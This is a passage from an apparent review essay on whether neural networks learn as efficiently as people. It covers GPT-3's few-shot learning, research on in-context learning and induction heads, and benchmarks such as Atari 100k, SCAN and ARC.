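Brown and colleagues listed "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" among GPT-3's limitations, because it still trained on far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. They hoped that better algorithms or experience of the physical world would reduce the amount. They also expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach a limit, and might already be reaching it, and that researchers would probably have to combine it with something else. On this point, they were closer to Marcus than the debate about GPT-3 would suggest.

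Their other doubt was whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt at all, or only recognises one it had already learned during training. On a standard test of French-to-English translation, for example, GPT-3 scored 21.2 with only an instruction, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64 examples. These are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Since a single translated sentence can't teach anyone French, GPT-3 must have learned its French from the small share of its training text that was not in English, and the example mainly made clear what to do with that knowledge.

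Brown and colleagues thought the model was more likely to be learning something new with the word puzzles and the invented words, because the puzzles are rare in ordinary text and the model could hardly do them without examples, but they weren't certain. They pictured tasks falling along a range from repeating a familiar exercise to learning a skill from scratch. They added that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

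### The case that more data produces concepts

When the paper came out, the common view was that OpenAI had built a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, for only moderate gains, as Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later. But participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that the model's abilities had come merely from greater size and more data.

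Branwen had taken that view from the start. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that simple networks become ever more intelligent if they are large enough and train on enough varied data. He thought GPT-3 had shown that the critics were wrong and wrote: "all honor to the fanatics, shame and humiliation to the critics!"

Branwen reverses the critics' argument that networks need many examples because they don't form concepts. He holds that networks don't form concepts until they have many examples, because shortcuts are easier to learn. He suggests that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is easier when the training set is small. Text from the whole internet contains far too many sums to store, so a network trained on it does better with the general method. The small network that learned addition modulo 113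 made a similar switch from memorising to a general method, though mostly because its training penalised large weights.

The same reasoning would account for few-shot learning. Web text contains many short sequences that each follow their own pattern, such as lists, quizzes and translated phrases. There are too many patterns to learn one by one, so a network can predict these sequences better if it learns to infer each pattern from the first few items. Nobody designed GPT-3 to do this, whereas researchers had created thousands of small practice tasks to train earlier meta-learning systems.

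Branwen also explains why so much text is needed. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of error. Since the sentence has 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character. Mistakes about spelling or common words add far more error in total, so training corrects those first. Many rare mistakes remain at the end, about who is alive, what melts or why someone did something, and each adds almost nothing to the average. A learner trained only on this average needs an enormous amount of text before such mistakes matter.

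If this is right, the need for data comes from the way the network learns, and the network may understand more as it trains on more. But Branwen offers this mostly as conjecture, about questions that researchers still debated. He admits that the argument that predicting text well enough must require understanding had never convinced him on its own, because learning to predict that well might take more text than exists. GPT-3's results persuaded him that the idea was working in practice. But GPT-3's poor scores on longer sums show that the general method had not fully succeeded, at least in the form Brown and colleagues tested.

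The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text but expected little to come of it. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, he predicted that they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would only get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning. Because he and Branwen disagreed about models that did not exist yet, GPT-3's scores could not show who was right.

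### Grape juice and a sawn-off door

Marcus remained unconvinced. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague ran their prompts. Most of the prompts were beginnings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue.

In one story given to GPT-3, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, a dinner party host has a table too wide for the doorway. GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. In GPT-3's continuation of a story about a lawyer with stained suit trousers, the lawyer went to court in a bathing suit. GPT-3 also failed to identify where someone's clothes were after the person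 left them at the dry cleaner's.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words go together but nothing about the world. On their account, it wrote that the drinker was dead because stories often end that way after phrases like "so you drink it", without any check on whether grape juice is poisonous.

Marcus and Davis anticipated the reply that GPT-3 might have the knowledge but fail to use it, and they gave an example. When the prompt explained that some of the actions described were dangerous and others fine, and offered "dangerous" and "safe" as answers, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Marcus and Davis responded that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a strong reason not to rely on GPT-3, but weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge, since people's answers also depend on how a question is worded. However, a single correct choice between two options could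 easily be luck.

Their examples don't show how often GPT-3 made such mistakes, because by their own account they had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that it handled sensibly. The first continuation is not absurd as fiction, since a story that dwells on a strange drink may be heading for a poisoning. The sawn-off door is harder to excuse, and it fits with a weakness that Brown and colleagues had themselves noticed. They found that GPT-3 had particular trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

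A better answer to a published prompt doesn't show that a model has improved generally. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) retested a question about a supposed correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, which GPT-3 had earlier answered with various kinds of nonsense. In March 2022 it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. The model may have improved generally, or someone at OpenAI may have corrected that particular answer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new questions of the same kind.

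Marcus and Davis were testing the finished model, so these failures do not depend on how many examples GPT-3 had needed. Marcus had put the number of examples per task first on his list in 2018, but it was no longer a major part of the case against language models.

### Hinton changes his mind

GPT-3 and its successors learned by backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton had distrusted in 2017. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were already very close to that (Fortune, 2023).

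Hinton gave some of his reasons at a conference the same week. According to Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain. He now pointed out that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. Many copies of a model can also share whatever one of them learns. He compared such a system to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss.

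Hinton's comparison treats the need for so much data as a strength. No person could see 100 million patients in a lifetime, however efficiently they learned, so a machine that learns less from each patient may still end up knowing more. But this doesn't answer the critics' point about efficiency, because a doctor who learns as much from a thousand patients as a machine does from 100 million still learns more from each patient.

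### The gap moves

The critics' argument began with the premise that networks need far more examples of a new task than people do. After GPT-3, this was no longer true of all networks. A network with enough pretraining could do many language tasks after a handful of examples, and some after none. It still needed a lot of data, but most of that data was now used in pretraining, before anyone gave it the task.

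A critic could restate the premise in terms of total experience, but the rest of the argument follows less easily from that. A network might acquire useful concepts during pretraining and then, like a person, need only a few examples of a new task.

The critic could instead keep counting examples of the new task, but would then have to explain why learning from a few examples is a sign of concepts in people but not in GPT-3. The most promising answer is that GPT-3 only recognised the tasks from its training text, rather than learning them from the examples. That would explain its translation results well, but its use of invented words less well.

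Two earlier predictions now look partly right. Lake and colleagues had said that a machine would need a rich starting point to learn as quickly as people do. GPT-3 had one, but it acquired it from text, and its designers built in very little. Marcus had predicted that systems trained on unlabelled data would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. GPT-3 did need a lot of data, and nobody had given it explicit variables. Yet it could put a newly defined word where a noun or a verb belonged, which is a simple version of what Marcus thought required such variables.

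GPT-3's scores are now out of date, but language models still learn in context, and *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes this as a real and general-purpose capability of transformers. Patel estimates that the most advanced models of 2026 are pretrained on at least 50,000 times as many words as a typical person encounters. By that estimate, the gap between networks and people is now over thirty times as wide as it was when few-shot learning became well known.

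## Is in-context learning a kind of learning?

When a language model does a task after a few examples in the prompt, it may have learned the task from those examples, or the examples may only have shown which familiar task the user wants. Brown and colleagues could not rule out the second possibility for GPT-3.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these possibilities *task recognition* and *task learning*. In task recognition, the model identifies the kind of task and relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns from the examples which answers go with which inputs.

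### Examples as clues

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described task recognition mathematically. Like Branwen, they thought that a model learns to infer the pattern in a prompt because many of its training texts also follow a pattern. For example, a collection of short biographies may repeatedly give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was".

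On this account, the model behaves as if it were weighing up all the tasks it knows:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(answer | task, prompt) × *P*(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the known tasks, and each example updates the tasks' probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a model knows only two ways to continue "Marie Curie was", with a nationality or with an occupation, and that occupations are four times as common in its training text. In nationality texts, the person's actual nationality follows with probability 0.5 and the actual occupation with probability 0.05. In occupation texts, these probabilities are swapped. Without examples, "Polish" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and "physicist" has a probability of 0.41.

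The Einstein example is ten times as probable in a nationality text as in an occupation text, so it raises the odds on nationality from 1:4 to 10:4. The Gandhi example raises them to 100:4, a probability of 0.96. "Polish" now has a probability of 0.48 and "physicist" 0.07.

The examples contained no information about Curie, so the model must have learned in training that she was Polish. Two examples were enough because they only had to show which task the user wanted. A few examples can be enough even when there are many possible tasks. If each example rules out nine tenths of the remaining tasks, six can pick out one task in a million.

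Xie and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 artificial documents, each following one of five patterns. Small networks trained on these documents did better when the prompt contained more examples, or longer ones. Examples didn't help when a network had been trained on only one pattern, or when the prompt followed a pattern that was not among the five. We would expect this of a model that can only choose among tasks it was trained on.

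Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks, a model can pick up one of them from a limited number of examples, and that it does so more by identifying the task than by learning it.

Real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, if at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate a mathematical requirement that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. Even in the artificial text, reordering the same four examples could change a network's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

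### Random labels

If examples only help a model recognise the task, it should hardly matter whether their answers are correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The prompt for a sentiment task, for instance, might contain 16 short texts, each labelled positive or negative. The researchers replaced all the labels with random ones, so about half were wrong.

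Scores dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points and usually stayed well above the scores without any examples. Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere typically lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. When the prompt contained only texts or only labels, scores were about the same as with no examples, or worse. So the examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the texts and answers look like.

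Min and colleagues wrote that whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. Their results suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt in the strict sense of picking up from the examples which label belongs to which text. Models do learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. The researchers also warned that in-context learning may fail on any task whose answers the model can't already work out from its pretraining.

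Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial phrases when the labels were random. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) argued in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that the original experiment was likely to miss such effects. The experiment mostly used prompts with 16 examples, and random labels do more damage in longer prompts. GPT-3 was its only model with more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly. It also counted only which label the model chose, although a model can assign much less probability to the right label and still choose it.

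Kossen and colleagues therefore measured the probability a model gave to the right label, using as many examples as would fit in the prompt. For the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, random labels reduced this probability in all nine tasks, by between 4 and 55 per cent (as a geometric average). Smaller models also nearly always did worse with random labels on tasks they could otherwise do better than by guessing.

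### When the labels are wrong on purpose

Random labels give a model nothing to learn, so ignoring them does no harm. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) instead reversed the labels consistently, labelling every positive text in the prompt "negative" and every negative text "positive". They still scored the model's answers by the usual meanings of the labels. A model that relied on its pretraining would do well, while one that followed the prompt would score far below 50 per cent.

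When the labels were reversed, small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell to roughly chance but no lower. Its successor, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 per cent with ordinary labels to 22.5 per cent with reversed ones. It would have scored about 9.7 per cent if it had followed the reversed labels perfectly, so its earlier training still had some effect.

Another test replaced the usual labels with the meaningless "foo" and "bar", so a model could tell which label to use only from the examples. Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, but large ones did almost as well. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

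Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 sets of questions, using models from three families. With random labels, scores were better than guessing but barely improved with larger models or more examples. With meaningless labels, small models did badly however many examples they got, while large models improved steadily with more. The largest GPT-3 and Meta's 66-billion-weight OPT model needed only 16 examples to do as well with meaningless labels as with correct, ordinary ones. This suggests that even small models can recognise a task, but only large ones can learn new labels from the prompt.

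Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition between them are worse at in-context learning.

But reversed labels require a model to learn very little. It learned to tell favourable texts from unfavourable ones in pretraining, and the prompt adds a single bit of information about which group to call "positive". With "foo" and "bar", the model must also work out which difference between the texts matters, but it usually knows that difference already. Pan and colleagues accept that large models may be matching the examples to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of task recognition.

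Kossen and colleagues tested models on a task that could not have been in their training data. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and asked Llama 2 to work out, from labelled examples, which of the two had written a new message. Its accuracy rose with the number of examples and was significantly better than guessing. Llama 2 may well have learned in training how writing styles differ in general, but it could have learned these two people's habits only from the prompt.

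Even so, the models fell short of an ideal learner, which would treat all the examples equally and, given enough of them, follow them whatever it had believed before. The models gave more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. When the labels in the prompt contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, its performance improved with more examples but then levelled off, and none of the extra instructions the researchers tried solved the problem.

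### Twenty unknown numbers

Researchers can rarely be sure what a language model's training text contained. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on numbers alone. Each prompt listed inputs with their outputs under a hidden rule, followed by a new input whose output the network had to predict.

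In the simplest case, the rule multiplies the input by a fixed number. From 2 → 6 and 5 → 15, one can infer that the number is 3 and that 4 should give 12. In the experiment, each input consisted of 20 numbers, and the rule multiplied each of them by its own hidden weight and added up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

Each prompt used a rule with a new random set of 20 hidden weights, separate from the network's own weights, which stayed fixed during the test. Twenty examples are just enough to solve for 20 unknowns, so the standard method, *least squares*, then makes no error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

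The network had learned a method for finding the weights, and wasn't just looking up a similar rule among the 32 million it had trained on. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the most similar of those rules would have given an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times the network's. They then trained a network on only 10,000 different rules, and it did about as well, although the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.5. A network could also learn more complicated rules if it had trained on rules of that type. After 100 examples from a small decision tree it had never seen, it could predict the tree's results more accurately than standard algorithms for learning such trees.

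This result rules out the simplest version of task recognition, in which a model picks one item from the list of tasks it trained on, but not the Bayesian account. Suppose a learner expects the 20 weights to be independent random numbers from a bell curve around zero, which is how Garg and colleagues chose them. Bayes' rule then leads to the same predictions as least squares. Such a learner treats infinitely many tasks as possible from the start, and finding the right one is the same as learning the 20 weights.

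The transformer needed only 20 to 40 examples of a new rule because it had already trained on rules of the same kind. By contrast, Xie and colleagues' networks failed on patterns outside the five they had trained on. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a network needs to train on a wide variety of tasks before it learns a method that works on new ones.

A rival explanation is that a transformer does something like ordinary training while it processes the prompt. Ott summarises work by Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues, who found that transformers trained on such number problems make nearly the same predictions as gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of weights used in training. In simplified transformers, each layer can perform one such step by changing the numbers it passes to the next layer, while the network's own weights stay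 the same. But Kossen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the arguments for a general learning algorithm, whether Bayesian inference or gradient descent, were largely theoretical and had little solid evidence from real language models.

### A circuit that continues patterns

Researchers understand one mechanism of in-context learning in some detail. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. Components called *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, describes heads that continue a sequence A B … A with B. If "the cat sat" occurs early in a text, such a head makes "sat" more probable the next time the text reaches "the cat".

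As *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains, this takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token. The list of numbers for B now indicates that B came after A.
2. When A occurs again, the *induction head* in a later layer looks for tokens that came after an A, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which makes B more probable as the next token.

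This works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training, because the heads implement a rule rather than a list of word pairs. It is a small example of a network treating tokens as variables, which Marcus had thought would need special machinery. The rule is only to repeat whatever followed the current token last time, but Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads also play a major role in less literal forms of in-context learning.

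*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models depend on induction heads by switching them off while the models predicted artificial sequences of tokens. Without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than guessing, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before, though still better than guessing. Switching off the same number of other heads made little or no difference. So these models did need induction heads for this task, though the task suits such heads particularly well.

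Induction heads form in language models during training, without anyone designing them. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the length of the training sequences. Sequences twice as long would need about four times as much training.

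The kind of data also matters. Stephanie Chan and colleagues studied this in 2022 with Omniglot characters. According to a summary by Pan and colleagues, they identified several properties of training data that lead to in-context learning, all of which ordinary language has. One is that items come in bursts. A word like "zebra" may occur ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, so earlier parts of the article help to predict the rest. Another is a long tail of rare items, which occur too seldom for a network to learn much about each one in advance. A third is that the same item can have different labels on different occasions, so the network has to get the right label from the context.

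These findings help to explain why in-context learning appeared in models trained on huge amounts of varied text, although nobody had asked for it.

### Tasks as directions

After seeing France with Paris and Italy with Rome, a model can name the capital of Japan. Copying alone can't explain this, because "Tokyo" is not in the prompt. Researchers have found that models also form a compact representation of the task, called a *function vector*, which is a list of numbers that certain attention heads produce at the end of the prompt. If researchers add this vector to the model's internal activity while it processes the word "Japan" without any examples, the model tends to respond with "Tokyo". If they erase the output of these heads, in-context learning collapses.

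Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how a model combines several examples. They blocked the model's attention so that it could use only one example at a time, and recorded the function vector for each. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these single-example vectors. In their main model, the sum accounted for at least 87 per cent of the variance on average. Adding the sum to a prompt without examples had most of the effect of adding the original vector.

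The weights in the sum depend partly on how informative the examples are. If the task is to capitalize letters, the example "A → A" also fits copying, but "b → B" does not. Wang and colleagues' model attended more to examples that fitted only one task, especially when it could compare them with the other examples. This resembles the Bayesian account, in which an example matters only to the extent that it is more probable under one task than under another.

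Function vectors fit the task recognition account well in cases like this. The examples supply a short instruction, roughly "give the capital", and the weights already contained the knowledge that Tokyo is the capital of Japan.

In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove that if a prompt doesn't contain enough information to tell two tasks apart, some error will remain however large the model is and however much data it trained on. In one of their examples, a patient rates pain from 1 to 10, but the right treatment depends on finer differences. A human doctor who had only that number would face the same limit, so it is not a sign of poor learning.

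### Copying or combining

A model can also give the right answer by copying the most similar example, without working out the rule. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which copying and working out the rule lead to different answers. It resembles Lake and Baroni's test of whether a network that knows "jump" and "walk twice" can carry out "jump twice".

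Each prompt defines a tiny language with invented words. In one, the ending "-il" means small, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt then shows the forms for "small one", "small many" and "big one", each with a different word. For "big one", the word "zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The model has to form "big many" from the new word "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings of "zud-or-um" would produce "wug-or-um" instead. The endings and their meanings change with every prompt, so a model can't know them from pretraining.

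The researchers tested 17 models with public weights and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Six models gave a much higher probability to the copied answer, eight to the right one, and three were in between. Size did not determine the result. Pythia-12B, an older model with 12 billion weights, favored the copied answer, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

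Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through its pretraining. At first, the ending in the most similar example influenced its answer most. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question became more influential. But the model chose the right form more often than chance only from about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could produce it without a list of options only after about 3.6 trillion. If each token counts as a word, 3.6 trillion tokens is 18,000 times as much language as a typical person meets by adulthood. Of the 16 series of models they followed this way, 11 never reached the required accuracy.

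More text of the same kind did not necessarily help. A small model kept copying after training on another billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it. In an even smaller model, the researchers suppressed the heads that favoured copying, but it still could not produce the right form. Training on artificial documents that define endings and then require the model to supply them did work. Lake and Baroni had suggested a similar remedy in 2017. But the benefit was narrow. Training on a different set of exercises, based on definitions in real documents, made a model better at following new meanings for labels but did not improve its use of endings.

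These results support the critics' claims that networks need a lot of experience and that some skills transfer poorly. But they count against the stronger claim that networks can only match patterns, because eight of the models usually preferred a new combination of endings that appeared only in the prompt.

### Recognition, learning and understanding

If a model only recognises a familiar task, any understanding it has of the task comes from pretraining. Its success after three examples is therefore not evidence that it can form a concept from so few, but it isn't evidence against understanding either. A French teacher who translates a sentence after seeing two translated examples has also only recognised the task, yet still understands French.

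A model may learn something new from the prompt and still understand very little of it. The copying models in Yang and colleagues' test also used new information, and they would have correctly answered any question where the most similar example happened to have the right endings. Whether a model has grasped a rule depends on what it can do when copying gives the wrong answer. The models that combined the endings in that test had a limited but real grasp of a new rule. Success with ordinary labels doesn't show that a model has such a grasp, however few examples it needed.

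Each answer therefore seems to be right for some tasks. Translating from French and naming capitals are mostly recognition. Working out the weights of a new rule, the habits of two letter writers or the endings of an invented language requires information that only the prompt contains, even if the method for using it comes from pretraining. The same is true of a person who learns what a schmister is by combining ideas they already have.

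In-context learning clearly differs from human learning in that whatever the model picks up is lost when the prompt ends. Users can save the examples and supply them again, but a model that had worked through ten thousand invented languages would begin the next one exactly as it began the first. Llama 2 would have to see the labelled messages again each time someone asked who had written a new one, whereas a child who has learned what a zebra is from one picture can usually still recognise a zebra the following week.

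## Can current models master an unfamiliar task from little experience?

Researchers still run new systems on the tests that critics used in the late 2010s, and have added tests of unfamiliar puzzles, games and languages. A system can succeed on any of these tests because it learns the new task efficiently, because it has already trained extensively on similar ones, or both.

### Frostbite in two hours

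In 2020 Kaiser and colleagues proposed Atari 100k, a test that limits a program to 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. In each step the program chooses a joystick move, which the game repeats for four frames. The limit is therefore 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). The professional gamer had roughly this much practice, whereas the DQN had 500 times as much.

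Researchers express each score as a percentage of the gamer's, with random play counted as zero:

100 × (program − random) / (gamer − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives the usual reference scores for Frostbite as 65.2 for random play and 4,334.7 for the gamer.

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first program to beat the gamer on average within this limit. It learns a model of the game as it plays and uses the model to search through possible sequences of moves before choosing each move. Its mean score over the 26 games was 194 per cent of the gamer's, but it scored only 296 points at Frostbite, hardly more than random play.

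The mean can hide such failures because a few very high scores dominate it. EfficientZero scored about 414 points at Breakout, where the gamer averaged 30.5. That counts as 1,432 per cent and alone adds 55 percentage points to the mean.

Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) did much better at Frostbite with BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster". Like the DQN, BBF estimates the value of each move and doesn't plan with a model of the game, but it uses a larger network and trains on each stored moment of play about 250 times on average. This much repetition can make a network rely too heavily on its early experience, so BBF periodically resets some of its weights to random values and moves others partway toward them.

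Two later programs learn a model of each game and practise inside it. Hafner and colleagues published DreamerV3 in *Nature* in 2025. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) describes a successor that focuses especially on whatever moves on the screen.

| Program | Mean over 26 games | Median | Frostbite points | Frostbite, % of gamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% | 296 | 5% |
| BBF | 225% | 92% | 2,385 | 54% |
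| DreamerV3 | 125% | 49% | 3,377 | 78% |
| DyMoDreamer | 157% | 71% | 722 | 15% |

DyMoDreamer beats DreamerV3 on average but falls far behind it at Frostbite. DreamerV3's Frostbite score is uncertain, though. *NASDAQ* (2026) also gives 3,377, taken from the original paper, while *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling* lists 909, probably from an earlier version of the program. Scores also vary a lot from run to run. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) ran BBF five more times and got an average of 2,419 with a standard deviation of 1,468. Its improved version of BBF averaged 1,955. There is no clear sign of progress at Frostbite since 2023.

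Compared with the DQN, though, the improvement is very large. An early successor of the DQN reached 19 per cent of the gamer's score after 116 hours, and BBF reached 54 per cent in less than two hours. BBF learns each game from scratch, without pretraining, so this is a real gain in sample efficiency on the new task. Researchers achieved it with better training methods and more computation. But they tuned those methods for years on the same well-known games, so the programs start with some benefit from their designers' experience of Atari.

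People still learn Frostbite faster. Tomer Ullman scored 3,520 points after five minutes of practice, slightly more than DreamerV3's best reported average after nearly two hours. Atari 100k measures only the ordinary score, so it doesn't show whether any of these programs could switch to touching every ice floe exactly once. That ability to switch goals was the part of the Frostbite argument that concerned understanding.

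### Letters and commands

Progress on Omniglot, the collection of handwritten characters, came partly from combining neural networks with the critics' ideas. Feinman and Lake (2021), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept the idea that a character is a program made of strokes but let neural networks learn which strokes and connections are likely. After training on the background characters, their system had an error rate of 5.7 per cent on new ones, compared with 3.3 per cent for Bayesian Program Learning and at most 4.5 per cent for people. The system also did four of the kinds of task in the full challenge, including splitting a character into strokes and drawing new examples.

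The system needed one example of each new character and a modest amount of related training, but its designers had again built in strokes and a way of drawing them. Purely neural systems have also improved at drawing. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin and colleagues (2023) tested networks that generate an image by gradually removing noise from it. These networks had begun to approach people's ability to draw variations of a single example, though people's drawings were still more original and easier to recognise.

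Lake and Baroni challenged the critics' argument more directly by using an ordinary transformer to solve the SCAN test they had created, which uses commands such as "jump twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they changed how the model was trained but added no special machinery for rules.

The training consisted of many short episodes. In each, the network received a few commands with the right responses, then had to respond to a new command. Lake and Baroni changed the meanings of words between episodes, so "jump" might mean jumping in one and turning left in the next. To do well, the network had to work out what "jump" meant from the examples, rather than store a meaning in its weights, and combine it with the meanings of the other words. On the "jump" test, its error rate was below 1 per cent, compared with almost 99 per cent for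 the best network of 2017.

Lake and Baroni also compared a network of this kind with people. Twenty-five participants saw 14 examples of an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. The participants then had to work out what new phrases meant. People's answers were exactly right 80.7 per cent of the time and the network's 82.4 per cent. The network and the people made similar mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes in the network's training.

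The network needed only a few examples of each new language, but only after training on about 100,000 others of the same type. The results show that a standard network can acquire compositional skill through practice, as Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2017, but the skill was limited to the kind of generalisation it had practised. When SCAN commands called for longer sequences of actions than any in training, the network got every one of them wrong, whereas a person who can follow a command to jump twice can easily follow one to jump twenty times.

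### A new rule in every puzzle

Chollet designed his test, ARC, so that practising one task would help little with the next. Each puzzle in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that the solver typically sees two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids and must apply the same change to a new grid. The change might be, for example, to remove everything except the largest shape.

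Suppose the first pair begins with a blue shape of seven cells, a red one of four and a green one of two, and ends with only the blue shape. The rule could be to keep the blue shape or to keep the largest one. In the second pair, the largest shape is red, and only it remains, which rules out colour. The new grid has a large yellow shape and several small ones. The solver must produce a grid with only the yellow shape, in its original position. It gets two attempts, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

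Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 solved 97 and 98 per cent of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did badly at first, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2024, solved only about 5 per cent. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI had also trained it on some of the published puzzles.

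In 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, while o3 solved about 3 per cent. The best entry in that year's public competition, which strictly limits computation, solved 24 per cent. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

These models get as few examples of each new rule as a person does. But they have also had vast pretraining, and their developers have had years to make practice puzzles in the same format. A high score could reflect both the pretraining and the practice, so Chollet's warning that developers can use data to raise a model's skill applies here. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this practice the models have had.

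A much smaller system learned to solve many ARC puzzles from closely related training, without text from the web. Cognizant reports that its research lab trained a network with 75 million weights from scratch, using only ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. The network solved about 76 per cent of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of a grid, which a language model has to learn.

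Designers can also replace some of the training data with knowledge they build in. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. By their own measurement, it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a low score but one achieved without learning from other puzzles.

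### Games without instructions

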